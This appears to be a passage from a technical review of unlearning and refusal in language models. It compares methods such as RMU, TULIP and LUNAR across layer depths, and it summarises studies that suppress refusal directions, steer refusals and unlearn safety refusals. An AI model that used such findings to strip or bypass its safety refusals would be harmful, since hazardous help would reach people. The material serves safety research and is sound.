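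Adaptive RMU makes this correction by replacing c with β‖h₀(x_F)‖, so that the target is always β times as long as the original hidden state. In the main experiments, β was 5. Adaptive RMU lowered average accuracy on WMDP's biology questions by 13.1% more than RMU at layers 3 to 10 and by 15.6% more at layers 11 to 31. On the cybersecurity questions, it lowered average accuracy by 3.6% and 9.6% more than RMU at the same layers. At layer 7, biology accuracy was 23.7%, compared with 28.8% for RMU and 63.7% before unlearning. Accuracy on MMLU, which tests general knowledge, was slightly lower than with RMU, at 55.0% instead of 56.8%.

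RMU's weakness at later layers therefore came largely from the length of its target, so it isn't evidence that those layers are unsuitable for unlearning. However, successful unlearning there would leave earlier layers unchanged. When l is 31, only layers 29 to 31 change, so whatever was readable at layer 28 stays readable. A method that applies its loss to hidden states can therefore still produce the result that the late-layer account describes.

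A change at layer 7 affects nearly the whole network, but this does not guarantee erasure either. Huu-Tien and colleagues analyse an ideal case in which every forget-set token has the hidden state cu + ε, where ε is a small random error. The later layers receive almost the same vector for every question, so they cannot give a specific answer. The highest token scores were indeed lower in the unlearned model. But if ε differs systematically between questions, it can still encode the answer, and a trained probe can magnify small differences. This may be why generative probes recovered so much from RMU models.

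The same analysis suggests why RMU resists jailbreaks. Some automated attacks use gradients to decide which words to add to a prompt, and these gradients are close to zero when the hidden state barely depends on the prompt. The search for a jailbreak then fails, even if the knowledge is still in the weights.

### Training one layer for several languages

*Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* compares layers at different depths by training one layer at a time. The researchers fine-tuned three models on chemistry, history and law questions in seven to twelve languages. They then made the models unlearn chemistry using only the English, Spanish and Portuguese questions, and tested whether the models also unlearned it in the other languages.

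MUTE is a method for finding a layer whose hidden states depend more on meaning than on language. First, the layer's hidden states for the same questions in different languages must be more similar, as measured by CKA, than the average across all layers. Second, the layer must have a low language-specificity score, which is the average cosine similarity between different questions in the same language minus that between different questions in different languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, layers 8 to 23 of 32 met both requirements. The experiments used layer 9 for RMU and SimNPO, and layer 20 for SLUG, which takes one large gradient step on a single layer's attention weights.

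The table shows average accuracy over seven languages, in percent, with chemistry first and retained subjects second. Before unlearning, the averages were 75% for chemistry and 59% for retained subjects.

| Loss | Layer 2 or 3 of 32 | Chosen layer | Layer 30 of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 1.0 / 21.9 | 1.3 / 54.7 | 74.0 / 59.1 |
| SimNPO | 0.7 / 55.3 | 0.0 / 58.6 | 68.9 / 58.1 |
| SLUG | 0.0 / 0.0 | 35.4 / 31.4 | 75.0 / 59.7 |

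RMU at layer 2 did the most damage in languages it had not trained on. Accuracy on subjects the model was meant to retain fell from 58% to 1% in German and from 62% to 0% in Italian, but only from 84% to 63% in English. The researchers conclude that shallow edits ruin the representations that all languages depend on. SimNPO also removed chemistry knowledge when it trained an early layer, but it preserved most of the knowledge the model was meant to retain. The damage therefore depends on the loss function as well as the depth of the layer.

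Unlearning at layer 30 had almost no effect. The researchers attribute this to deep layers having split into separate regions for each language. That could explain why an English edit fails to affect German, but RMU at layer 30 also left English accuracy on chemistry unchanged at 86%. An edit with so little effect can't show whether successful late edits suppress content or erase it.

The settings may have contributed to this failure, because the researchers tuned them at the chosen layer and reused them at every other depth. However, they report that deep edits still failed when they varied the learning rate, regularisation strength and number of steps. For RMU, the length of the target could again be the cause. SimNPO has no such target, so its weak result at layer 30 is more informative. It suggests that one late layer cannot easily suppress a whole subject, which agrees with the poor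 results in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* when only the last two layers were trained. The late-layer account concerns the last third of the network, but the researchers did not train layers 21 to 32 together in this experiment.

Whether intermediate layers work best also depends on what counts as intermediate. MUTE selected layer 9 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 5 of 30 in BLOOM-7b1 and layer 19 of 28 in Qwen-2.5-7B. The first two are in the first third of the network, and the last is just inside the final third. In Qwen, another layer worked better than the one MUTE selected. The next table gives averages over 12 languages for RMU, in percent.

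| Layer trained, of 28 | Chemistry | Retained subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 14.8 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 4.9 |
| 12 | 1.6 | 11.7 |
| 15 | 28.2 | 13.3 |
| 19 (chosen) | 15.8 | 13.3 |
| 23 | 33.7 | 14.0 |

Unlearning at layer 12 removed nearly all the chemistry knowledge, whereas unlearning at layer 19 left more than a third of it. Retained accuracy differed by less than two points. Yet layer 12 lies outside MUTE's recommended region, layers 19 to 24. Forgetting also doesn't change smoothly with depth, since it was worse at layer 15 than at either layer 12 or layer 19. The researchers tuned the settings for layer 19, which may have favoured it over layer 15.

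The chemistry scores of 0% to 2% suggest that unlearning disrupted the model's ability to give any answer to a chemistry question. The benchmark has four options per question, so guessing should score about 25%, but Llama scored only 12% in English before fine-tuning. The test apparently also required the answer in a particular form. A model fine-tuned only on history and law would probably have learned that form and got some chemistry questions right by guessing.

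The comparison with ordinary unlearning is also limited. When the researchers trained all layers, they used gradient ascent, which either left chemistry accuracy at 56% or cut retained accuracy to 20%, depending on the learning rate. MUTE did much better than both, but gradient ascent is a weak baseline. A fairer test would compare SimNPO in one layer with SimNPO in all layers.

### Choosing a layer for each token

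Kim and colleagues argue against using one layer for a whole forget set. They moved hidden states into a retrained model, and the results indicated that different answers finish forming at different depths. Their unlearning method, TULIP, therefore picks a layer for each token of each forget-set answer. Since a retrained model is usually unavailable, TULIP uses the logit lens to find the earliest layer from which the correct token stays the top prediction at every later layer.

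The forget loss for a token t is

cos²(φ(h), w_t),

where h is the hidden state at that layer, φ is the model's final normalisation and w_t is the token's row in the unembedding matrix. The loss is zero when the normalised hidden state is at right angles to the row, so unlike gradient ascent it has a lower limit. A retain loss keeps the hidden states for retained text close to the original ones, averaged over every layer.

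TULIP applies its forget loss at one layer per token, but the loss also trains every layer before it. The loss for a token that forms at layer 14 of 32 changes layers 1 to 14, and the loss for one that forms at layer 28 changes layers 1 to 28. Layers after the one where a token forms receive no gradient from that token's loss, so they can decode other hidden states as before.

The main tests used two benchmarks, TOFU and PISTOL. PISTOL is a set of questions about 20 invented contracts between 24 companies and people, and the model has to forget one contract but remember others that involve the same companies. Both benchmarks measure forget quality, the p-value from a statistical test comparing how strongly the unlearned and retrained models prefer wrong answers to right ones. A high p-value means the test found no clear difference between the models.

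| Benchmark and model | TULIP | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU, 10 authors, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.89 | 0.54 (LUNAR) |
| TOFU, 20 authors, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.72 | 0.16 (LUNAR) |
| TOFU, 20 authors, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.16 | 0.37 (LUNAR) |
| TOFU, 20 authors, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.51 | 0.11 (LUNAR) |
| PISTOL, Llama-2-7B | 0.80 | 0.25 (SimNPO) |
| PISTOL, Qwen3-4B | 0.75 | 0.75 (GradDiff) |

At one layer, LUNAR moves the hidden states for forget-set questions towards those that make a model refuse. TULIP beat it in most settings and usually preserved retained knowledge at least as well as the best alternative. The PISTOL forget set has only 20 questions, so even a sizeable difference there could give a high p-value, and the tie between TULIP and GradDiff is not very informative.

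TULIP also had the lowest WMDP scores in its comparison. It cut Zephyr-7B's accuracy on biology from 64.7% to 37.0%, while RMU cut it to 45.2%. On cybersecurity, TULIP's 26.7% was almost the same as SimNPO's 26.8%. The biology result looks less impressive next to the experiments on Adaptive RMU, where ordinary RMU brought the same model down to 28.8%. A likely reason is that Kim and colleagues used harmless texts about biology and cybersecurity as retain data, while Huu-Tien and colleagues used general text from Wikipedia, which makes it easier for the model to forget biology indiscriminately. TULIP's lead over RMU therefore holds for one benchmark setup.

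To test whether the choice of layer mattered, Kim and colleagues applied TULIP's loss at the same layer for every token. In Llama-3.1-8B, forget quality was highest near the penultimate layer, but still below TULIP's. This doesn't clearly support late-layer unlearning, because a loss at layer 31 of 32 trains almost the whole network. They then moved the loss a fixed number of layers before or after each token's estimated layer, and the estimated layer itself worked best. Later layers could apparently rebuild the answer if the loss came too early, and a loss that came too late also changed layers that decode other text. Each comparison used a single training run, though, and TULIP's forget quality on this task had a standard deviation of 0.13.

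TULIP's choice of layers also helped other methods. The table shows the effect of applying four existing losses at those layers, again in single runs. The retrained model scored 0.943 on retained knowledge.

| Method | Retained knowledge, original | Retained knowledge, TULIP's layers | Forget quality, original | Forget quality, TULIP's layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.797 | 0.944 | 0.000000004 | 0.0001 |
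| NPO | 0.859 | 0.945 | 0.394 | 0.545 |
| SimNPO | 0.875 | 0.940 | 0.003 | 0.112 |
| RMU | 0.942 | 0.937 | 0.088 | 0.394 |

For the three output losses, GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO, retained knowledge recovered almost completely once the forget loss no longer trained the layers after the estimated boundary. This suggests that the ordinary versions of these methods alter late-layer decoding, and that this is a large part of their damage. It is some of the better evidence that the late-layer account describes these methods. But forgetting did not get worse without those changes, so the methods don't need them. GradDiff's forget quality remained close to zero even after the improvement, so its outputs were still easy to distinguish from the retrained model's.

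When the TULIP model was asked to name the geology author whose name SimNPO and RMU had leaked, it invented "Anaya Jehangir", the same name the retrained model gave. The match may only mean that this name is the most natural guess for a model fine-tuned on the other authors. TULIP also gave the same false name as the retrained model for an author born in Tokyo, but so did NPO and SimNPO.

TULIP withstood rewording better than the output losses, with a forget quality of 0.81 on paraphrased questions compared with 0.06 for NPO. Storing the weights with 4-bit precision reduced TULIP's forget quality from 0.89 to 0.30, perhaps because the edit is too small to survive rounding. Neither test checks whether the answer is still in the hidden states. Failing to find it with the logit lens would prove little, because TULIP removes the direction that the lens reads and the answer could survive in another.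 A probe or a relearning test on held-out facts would be better suited to finding it.

### Why the best depth differs

The table separates the three depths for the main experiments.

| Experiment | Loss applied to | Weights trained | Best depth | Judged by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Outputs | Feed-forward networks in chosen layers | Layers 2–7 of 28, or 2–8 of 32 or 42 | Question format, relearning, probes |
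| Huu-Tien and colleagues, RMU | Hidden states at layer l | Layers l − 2 to l | l from 3 to 10 of 32 | WMDP accuracy |
| MUTE with RMU | Hidden states at layer l | Layer l | Layers 9 and 16 of 32, or 12 of 28 | Accuracy in several languages |
| MUTE with SimNPO | Outputs | One layer | Layer 9 of 32 | Accuracy in several languages |
| Kim and colleagues, same layer for all tokens | Hidden states at layer l | Layers 1 to l | l near 31 of 32 | Forget quality |

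All five experiments had their best results when the weights in early or middle layers could train, including the experiment in the last row, which seems to contradict the others. They are strong evidence that unlearning can work without changing the late layers. They are much weaker evidence on whether such unlearning erases more than ordinary unlearning does, because only Guo and colleagues compared the two with both probes and relearning, and they found a small advantage or none over training the whole model.

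Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the choice of loss. RMU failed in later layers when its target vector had a fixed length, and a longer target largely fixed this. Training an early layer with RMU or SLUG damaged the model's performance in other languages, while training it with SimNPO mostly did not. An effect found with only one loss and one set of settings may therefore be due to the loss rather than the depth of the layer.

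Differences between models probably matter too. The same procedure removed chemistry completely at layer 16 of 32 in Llama but left most of it at layer 15 of 28 in Qwen, although both layers are about halfway through the network. Tuning the settings separately for each layer would have made this comparison more convincing.

The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. On WMDP accuracy and MUTE's chemistry scores, any failure to answer counts as successful unlearning, even if the model outputs nonsense. Forget quality is lower when a model avoids the right answer more strongly than a retrained model would. An aggressive edit to an early layer could therefore rank first on WMDP accuracy or MUTE's scores and last on forget quality.

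The effect of what the model has to forget is the hardest to isolate. One system in the SemEval-2025 competition favoured layers 0 to 5, and another favoured the middle-to-later layers. Work from 2026 on unlearning toxic language favours middle and late layers. Toxicity is a style rather than a fact about a named person, so there may be no early lookup to disrupt. That would fit Guo and colleagues' division between lookup and extraction, but testing it would require unlearning both a fact and a style in the same model, with the same loss at each depth.

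## Whether refusal sits in late layers and whether unlearning resembles it

Refusing a harmful request takes at least three steps. The hidden states have to represent the request as harmful, the model has to select refusal as its response, and it has to generate the words. Researchers have found these steps at different depths, and the first two mostly come before the last third of the network. This weakens one argument for the late-layer account of unlearning, which relies on an analogy with safety training. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests without removing what it knows, so if refusal sits in the late layers, unlearning that only stops answers might act there too.

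### Recognising a harmful request

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) popularized the refusal direction, which is a model's average hidden state for harmful prompts minus its average for harmless ones. In 13 open chat models, adding this direction made the models refuse harmless requests, and suppressing it stopped most refusals. Because safety-trained models refuse nearly all plainly harmful prompts, the direction could represent harm, refusal or a mixture. Zhao and colleagues (2025) later found that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, at different token positions.

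In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Shen Li and colleagues (2024) looked for the layers that matter most for telling malicious questions from normal ones, and found a small group of adjacent layers in the middle of the network. Freezing those layers during later fine-tuning preserved much of the models' refusal behaviour. These findings gave researchers an early reason to doubt that safety sits in late layers.

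Later measurements also show that probes can detect harmfulness well before the end of the computation. A recurrent-depth model passes its hidden state through the same stack of layers several times. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) tested three of these models with probes. After one loop, the probes separated harmful from harmless prompts with scores of 0.960 to 0.982, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.982 to 0.989 at full depth. The refusal direction took longer to settle, since the full-depth direction scored only 0.880, 0.887 and 0.966 on the one-loop states. Some of the information in those states was in a form that the full-depth direction does not pick up, much as the logit lens can miss content in a middle layer.

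Refusal becomes predictable later than harm. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) compared three forms of the same prompts in a model with at least 60 layers. The hidden states for the three forms already differed at layer 1, but the AUC for predicting refusal from them did not exceed 0.95 until layer 31. It peaked at 0.996 to 0.998 in layers 50 to 55.

A layer or component can carry a detectable sign of harm without controlling whether the model refuses. *SafeDepth* (2026) studies models that run only some of their layers for each token. A probe could detect harmful intent at layer 16 with an AUC of 0.946, but running or skipping a later layer, such as layer 21, could still reverse a refusal. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) found that in Falcon-Mamba-7B, a model without attention, harm can also be detected in a component that does not control refusal.

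### A late peak with an earlier cause

In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) give the best example of a signal that is largest in late layers but works best in earlier ones. They studied Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages with 19 layers, numbered 0 to 18. They computed a harm direction from the hidden states at the end of harmful and matched harmless prompts. They also computed a refusal direction by comparing the hidden states of refusing and complying replies at the point where the model gives its verdict.

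The difference between refusing and complying grew from 2.2 units at layer 4 to 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at layer 18. Judged by size, refusal happens late, but some of the growth may only be scale, because hidden states tend to lengthen with depth and those at layer 18 are unusually long. The difference was almost at right angles to the harm direction at every layer, with a cosine of at most 0.10.

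Steering gave a different result. Kompella and Mahajan took harmful requests that the model had answered, and added the harm direction at one layer as the model generated each token. The model refused 87% of these requests when the direction was added at layer 5, 93% at layer 8, 80% at layer 10, 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14. A random direction of the same size produced refusals in about 13% of cases. The refusal direction, which had separated the two outcomes cleanly, produced refusals in at most one case in five.

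An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that at layer 10 of 32, harmful and harmless prompts differ by 2 units along a harm direction. Because of that difference, each of layers 11 to 30 adds 1 unit along a second direction, which favours words such as "I cannot". By layer 30 the prompts differ by 20 units along the second direction, so any measure of the difference's size peaks there. Adding 2 units along the harm direction to a harmless prompt at layer 10 makes layers 11 to 30 add all 20 units, which gives the full push towards refusal. Adding 2 units along the second direction at layer 30 gives only a tenth of that push.

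In Sarvam-30B the effect also built up over many tokens. When Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction at layer 10 in a single pass, the log-probability of a refusal token, measured with the logit lens, rose by 1.7 nats at that layer. The gain shrank to 0.6 nats by layer 14, and at layer 18 the log-probability was 1.3 nats lower than without the addition. Repeating the addition at every token did produce refusals. Sarvam-30B reasons in writing before it answers, so a small shift at one token can change the text that later steps depend on. Models that answer at once may behave differently, but this test didn't include the study's second model, which doesn't reason in writing.

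Late layers can still affect whether the model refuses. In layer 18 of Sarvam-30B, the feed-forward part pushes towards refusal and attention counters it with nearly equal strength. Halving the attention output in that layer made the model refuse 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, and raised perplexity by only 9%.

Gemma-2-9B-IT, which has 42 layers, shows a roughly similar order. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, interfered with features linked to harmful content at three depths and scored the model's compliance from 0 to 5. The average score rose by 0.05 at layer 9, 0.85 at layer 20 and 0.75 at layer 31. Refusal therefore depended on something present by layer 20, in the middle third of the model. Each score comes from 10 to 20 prompts, and testing three layers can't show where between layers 9 and 20 the effect begins.

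In the same study, both middle and late layers affected how refusals were worded. When someone asks Gemma to reveal its instructions, it usually declines by describing itself as a language model. With the harmful-content direction added at layer 20, it still declined, but in terms of danger and harm. Such expressions rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with 1.13 to 2.16 when random directions were added. So the middle layers already carry information about what kind of refusal to write. Intervening at layer 31 also changed the wording, turning first-person refusals into warnings about the request.

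Activation patching studies tend to locate refusal in later layers. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests. In all three models, patching activations between paired harmful and harmless prompts had its largest effect in the late layers. For Llama, they suggest that early layers recognise harm and that layers from 16 of 32 onward carry out the refusal. But a late hidden state already contains the results of earlier layers, so patching it can transfer a refusal without showing which layers produced it. The same problem applies to the late coefficients that Hong and colleagues restored in unlearned models.

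| Model | Recognising harm | Settling on refusal | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-30B (layers 0–18) | Around layers 9–11 | Mostly by layers 11–12 | Layer 18, over many tokens |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT (42 layers) | – | Between layers 9 and 20 | Layers 20 and 31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned (32 layers) | Before layer 16 | – | From layer 16, strongest late |

### Which weights carry refusal

Hidden states show where refusal becomes visible or easy to influence, but not which weights safety training changed to produce it. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) tested the weights directly by copying parts of a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training and counting how many harmful requests the hybrid refused. The two pairs were RealSafe-R1-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (28 layers each) and saferlhf_ultra_sft with Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers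 each). The tests used only prompts that the safety-trained model refused and its partner answered.

The first tests used up to 30 prompts per condition. The table shows a larger test on the 28-layer pair, with 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Layer numbers start from 0.

| Weights copied | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| All attention weights | 8 | 2 |
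| All feed-forward weights | 61 | 33 |
| First five layers | 8 | 0 |
| Middle five layers | 8 | 0 |
| Last five layers | 8 | 0 |
| First half of the network | 24 | 4 |
| Second half of the network | 44 | 7 |
| Feed-forward weights, layers 8–11 | 13 | 1 |
| Feed-forward weights, layers 20–23 | 11 | 0 |

Copying the feed-forward weights consistently produced far more refusals than copying the attention weights. In the smaller tests, which covered both pairs and three sets of harmful prompts, it always produced at least 2.7 times as many. Copying the feed-forward weights also caused many unwanted refusals in the 28-layer pair.

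The evidence for layers 8 to 11 is much weaker. Zong and colleagues divided the feed-forward weights into blocks of four layers and, at each step of a search, added the block that gave the largest gain. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches, which the paper presents as a consistent concentration in the middle of the network. In four searches, the block led by only one refusal out of 30 prompts. In the other two, it tied with other blocks, once because every block scored zero, and won on a tie-break that counted other safe answers. Its lead of 13 to 11 in the larger test could also be due to chance. These layers are the ninth to twelfth from the input, so they cross the border between the early and middle thirds of the network.

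The effect of depth also differed between the two pairs. In the 28-layer pair, copying the second half of the network transferred more refusal than copying the first. In the Llama pair, copying the first half produced 18 refusals out of 30 on one set of prompts and 10 on another, and copying the second half produced none on either. The Llama comparison is confounded because the safety-trained model started from Meta's instruction-tuned version, while the recipient was the plain pretrained model. The copied weights therefore include the effects of general instruction training.

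Refusal in these models depends on feed-forward weights across much of the network, and no small group of layers was enough to transfer it. The last five layers alone transferred no more refusal than the first five. In the larger test, adding blocks one by one raised the number of refusals from 13 to 29, 42, 52, 54 and 64, and the last block lowered it to 61.

### How training changes the computation

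Where refusal appears also depends on how a model learned it. Nguyen and colleagues trained each of their three models in three ways on closely matched data. The first was supervised fine-tuning on example refusals, the second added written reasoning about why a request was safe or harmful, and the third, ORPO, used pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In all three models, the refusal directions after supervised fine-tuning and ORPO were closer to each other than either was to the direction after reasoning training.

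Nguyen and colleagues also measured the length of the refusal direction relative to the hidden states, which corrects for growth with depth. After supervised fine-tuning and ORPO, this relative length peaked at layers 22 to 27 of 32 in Llama and layers 22 to 30 of 36 in Qwen. Most of those layers fall in the last third, although the paper calls the peaks mid-layer. After reasoning training, the relative length rose gradually, without a sharp peak. In Llama, attention heads had the largest effects after supervised fine-tuning, and a feed-forward network did after reasoning training. On one set of attacks, 34.3% succeeded against Llama after supervised fine-tuning, 6.7% after reasoning training and 1.2% after ORPO.

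*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) traces the refusal direction of a small OLMo-2 model back to its training data. Training on the first tokens of refusals changes the hidden states along nearly the same direction that later separates refused prompts from answered ones. When most refusals begin with the same few words, these changes concentrate in few directions and refusal becomes easier to suppress. More varied openings can spread the changes across more directions, but according to the paper, variety alone is unlikely to be a complete defence.

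Qi and colleagues (2025) called safety training shallow, meaning that it mainly protects the first few tokens of a reply. Training on those tokens can change weights at any layer, so a refusal that is shallow in this sense can still start in the network's early layers.

A single direction also does not describe every refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger et al., 2025) found several directions that influence refusal independently. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compared four models and found that refusal depended on harm in two, on broader moral content in one, and on something unclear between them in the fourth. The models also differed in whether refusal became fixed early, at the layer where harm was readable, or later layers could still reverse it. Claims about the depth of refusal or unlearning therefore need to specify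 the model and the training method.

### Bypassing toxic features

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Andrew Lee and colleagues, 2024) made the first detailed comparison between safety training and something like suppression. The researchers studied GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, and found value vectors in its feed-forward networks that promote toxic words. When they used DPO to train the model to prefer non-toxic continuations, these vectors barely changed. Small weight changes across many layers shifted the hidden states so that text activated the vectors less often. The researchers could also restore the toxic behaviour, which confirmed that training had bypassed the features rather than removed them.

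Unlearning can leave value vectors unchanged as well, as Hong and colleagues found. Nguyen and colleagues cite Jain and colleagues (2024), who reported that supervised fine-tuning, DPO and unlearning all make only minimal changes to feed-forward weights when used for safety. The mechanisms are similar in that training reduces the use of content that stays in the weights, but this similarity isn't evidence that the change is in late layers. The shift that Andrew Lee and colleagues found ran through much of the network, so a model can suppress content without confining the change to its late layers.

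### Unlearning that relies on refusal

Some unlearning methods use refusal directly. LUNAR (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) builds on the hidden states that already lead a chat model to decline a question. It computes a vector r by averaging the hidden states for questions the model declines and subtracting the average for the forget set. It then trains one feed-forward matrix at a chosen layer so that the hidden state h for a forget-set question moves to h + r, while the states for retained questions stay the same. The later layers are unchanged and respond to the shifted state as they would to an unanswerable question.

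LUNAR changes the hidden states at a chosen layer and leaves the weights of later layers unchanged, which is the opposite of the late-layer account. It can still suppress the content rather than remove it, because adding the same vector to every forget-set state would leave the content readable to a probe.

Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, edits only the last quarter of the layers. The aim is to remove skills for cyberattacks without damaging the closely related skills for defence. For each attention output matrix W in those layers, the method collects the inputs that harmless questions produce and finds the main directions among them. These directions form the columns of a matrix V and hold 95% of the inputs' average squared length. The edited matrix is

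W′ = W + ΔW(I − VVᵀ),

where ΔW is the change that training would otherwise make. If an input h lies entirely within the directions in V, then (I − VVᵀ)h is zero and the layer's output for h stays the same. In practice up to 5% of the squared length falls outside, so the protection is approximate. The harmless directions took up 8.0% of the available dimensions in the last quarter of layers and 11.7% in the first, which is one of Ronchetti's reasons for editing late.

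The main version trains ΔW by gradient ascent on text about cyberattacks, with a limit on the loss. The training data contain no refusals. The table compares the models before and after training, in percent. Layers are numbered from 0.

| Model and layers edited | Hazardous requests refused | WMDP cybersecurity accuracy | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, 24–31 of 32 layers | 77.5 → 96.1 | 49.3 → 48.0 | 73.9 → 72.9 |
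| Gemma-3-4B, 25–33 of 34 layers | 69.4 → 76.7 | 41.1 → 40.6 | 57.1 → 56.3 |
| Granite-4.2-3B, 30–39 of 40 layers | 22.0 → 33.1 | 38.4 → 28.1 | 52.4 → 32.3 |
| SmolLM3-3B, 27–35 of 36 layers | 1.2 → 0.4 | 42.7 → 42.1 | 58.0 → 58.2 |

Refusals increased in the three models that already refused some hazardous requests, but not in SmolLM3, which had almost never refused them. Ronchetti argues that training makes the technical answer less likely, so a refusal takes its place if one was already fairly likely. Otherwise the model keeps answering. With only four models, the pattern is merely suggestive. The existing refusal rate also can't be the whole explanation, because Granite's rate rose more than Gemma's despite starting much lower.

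The knowledge itself stayed almost intact in Qwen, Gemma and SmolLM3. In Granite, accuracy fell by 10 points on the hazardous questions but by 20 on general knowledge, which looks more like damage than unlearning. Ronchetti accepts that the method mainly steers models towards refusing and doesn't erase the facts. The relearning test adds little evidence of durability because Qwen's accuracy on hazardous questions had dropped only from 49.4% to 48.2% before relearning began, so the model had little to recover.

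These experiments edit only the last quarter of layers, so they can't show that the depth of the edit caused the result. The same loss applied to earlier layers might also have turned hazardous answers into refusals. The experiments do show that a late edit can suppress open-ended answers while hardly changing multiple-choice accuracy, as the late-layer account would predict.

### Making a model unlearn its refusals

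In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) made refusal in a single domain the target of unlearning to see whether refusals in other domains would persist. The table gives refusal rates in percent for five of the seven domains they tested.

| Domain tested | Mistral-7B, original | After unlearning cybersecurity refusals | After unlearning safety refusals | Qwen2.5-7B, original | After unlearning cybersecurity refusals | After unlearning safety refusals |
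|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 93.0 | 10.0 | 13.0 |
| General safety | 94.0 | 64.0 | 36.6 | 98.0 | 91.0 | 18.3 |
| Toxicity | 100.0 | 99.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 71.0 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 | 100.0 | 94.5 | 62.0 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 28.0 | 9.5 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 25.0 |

Unlearning cybersecurity refusals had limited effects on other domains, mainly on general safety in Mistral. Unlearning general safety refusals had much broader effects. Adding retained refusals from the affected domains to the training data partly restored what the models had lost.

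To explain the pattern, Mushtaq and colleagues compared hidden states in Mistral before any unlearning. At layer 5 of 32, the main direction for cybersecurity prompts was most similar to the hidden states for safety prompts, while the safety direction overlapped with all the other domains. They conclude that domains whose hidden states are more similar in earlier layers are more prone to spillover.

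The match is real but weakly supported. It rests on two interventions, and toxicity doesn't fit well, because Mistral still refused 96.5% of toxicity prompts after unlearning general safety refusals. The safety prompts came from several broad benchmarks, so they may simply have covered more kinds of harm. The claim about earlier layers has even less support. The researchers chose layer 5 beforehand, citing work by Daniel Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025) that places the computation behind refusal in the early-middle layers. Without the same comparison at layers 15 and 28, we can't tell whether similarity at early layers predicts spillover better than similarity at late layers.

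The uneven spillover rules out one simple version of the late-layer account, in which unlearning only weakens the final wording that all refusals share. If that were true, unlearning cybersecurity refusals should also have reduced refusals about toxicity and bias, but it hardly did. The change must therefore depend on the topic of the request. The late layers could still produce this difference, because they receive information about the topic from earlier layers.

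### Shared mechanism or only shared depth

The parallel with refusal is strongest for methods that train a model to say "I don't know". Refusal training and this kind of unlearning both make a stock opening more likely in response to certain prompts. The OLMo-2 result suggests why that opening affects the hidden states. It also fits the finding by Lee, Kim and Jo that such a model could often continue a forgotten answer correctly once given the answer's true opening. In the multilingual study by Xiang and colleagues, directions computed from one set of forgotten authors restored answers about another. That resembles the refusal direction, which works across many harmful topics. None of these studies compared the two directions within one model. If adding a model's refusal direction made it say "I don't know" about a retained author, the case for a shared mechanism would be much stronger.

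LUNAR shares its mechanism with refusal by design, so its success is little evidence about other kinds of unlearning. Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning is more informative, because a method with no refusals in its training data still produced them in models that already tended to refuse. Unlearning through refusal probably matters for hazardous knowledge and much less for TOFU, since a chat model has little reason to refuse a question about a novelist's birthplace.

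For gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO in general, the evidence supports a much looser parallel with refusal. These methods lower the probability of an answer without specifying a replacement, and the models may then invent a fact, reword the answer or produce nonsense. Using the logit lens, Łucki and colleagues could read more answers after refusal training than after NPO or RMU, which suggests that the methods did not all have the same internal effect.

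Similarity curves that fall in the late layers show only that refusal and unlearning are alike in depth, because any change in the next word appears in those layers. The same caution applies to language specialisation in late layers. In Sarvam-30B, the overlap between the experts most associated with harm in English and those in the Indian languages fell from 0.43 at layer 11 to 0.03 at layer 18, on a scale from 0 to 1. Xiang and colleagues describe a similar division after unlearning, with shared middle layers and language-specific late ones. Both results probably reflect how multilingual models produce text, and they would look alike even if refusal and unlearning had nothing else in common.

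The analogy with refusal also gives the late-layer account less support than it seems to. In Sarvam-30B and Gemma-2-9B-IT, refusal was largely determined before the last third of the network. An unlearning method that worked exactly like refusal in those models would therefore alter hidden states in the middle layers, and the late layers would mostly turn that change into output.
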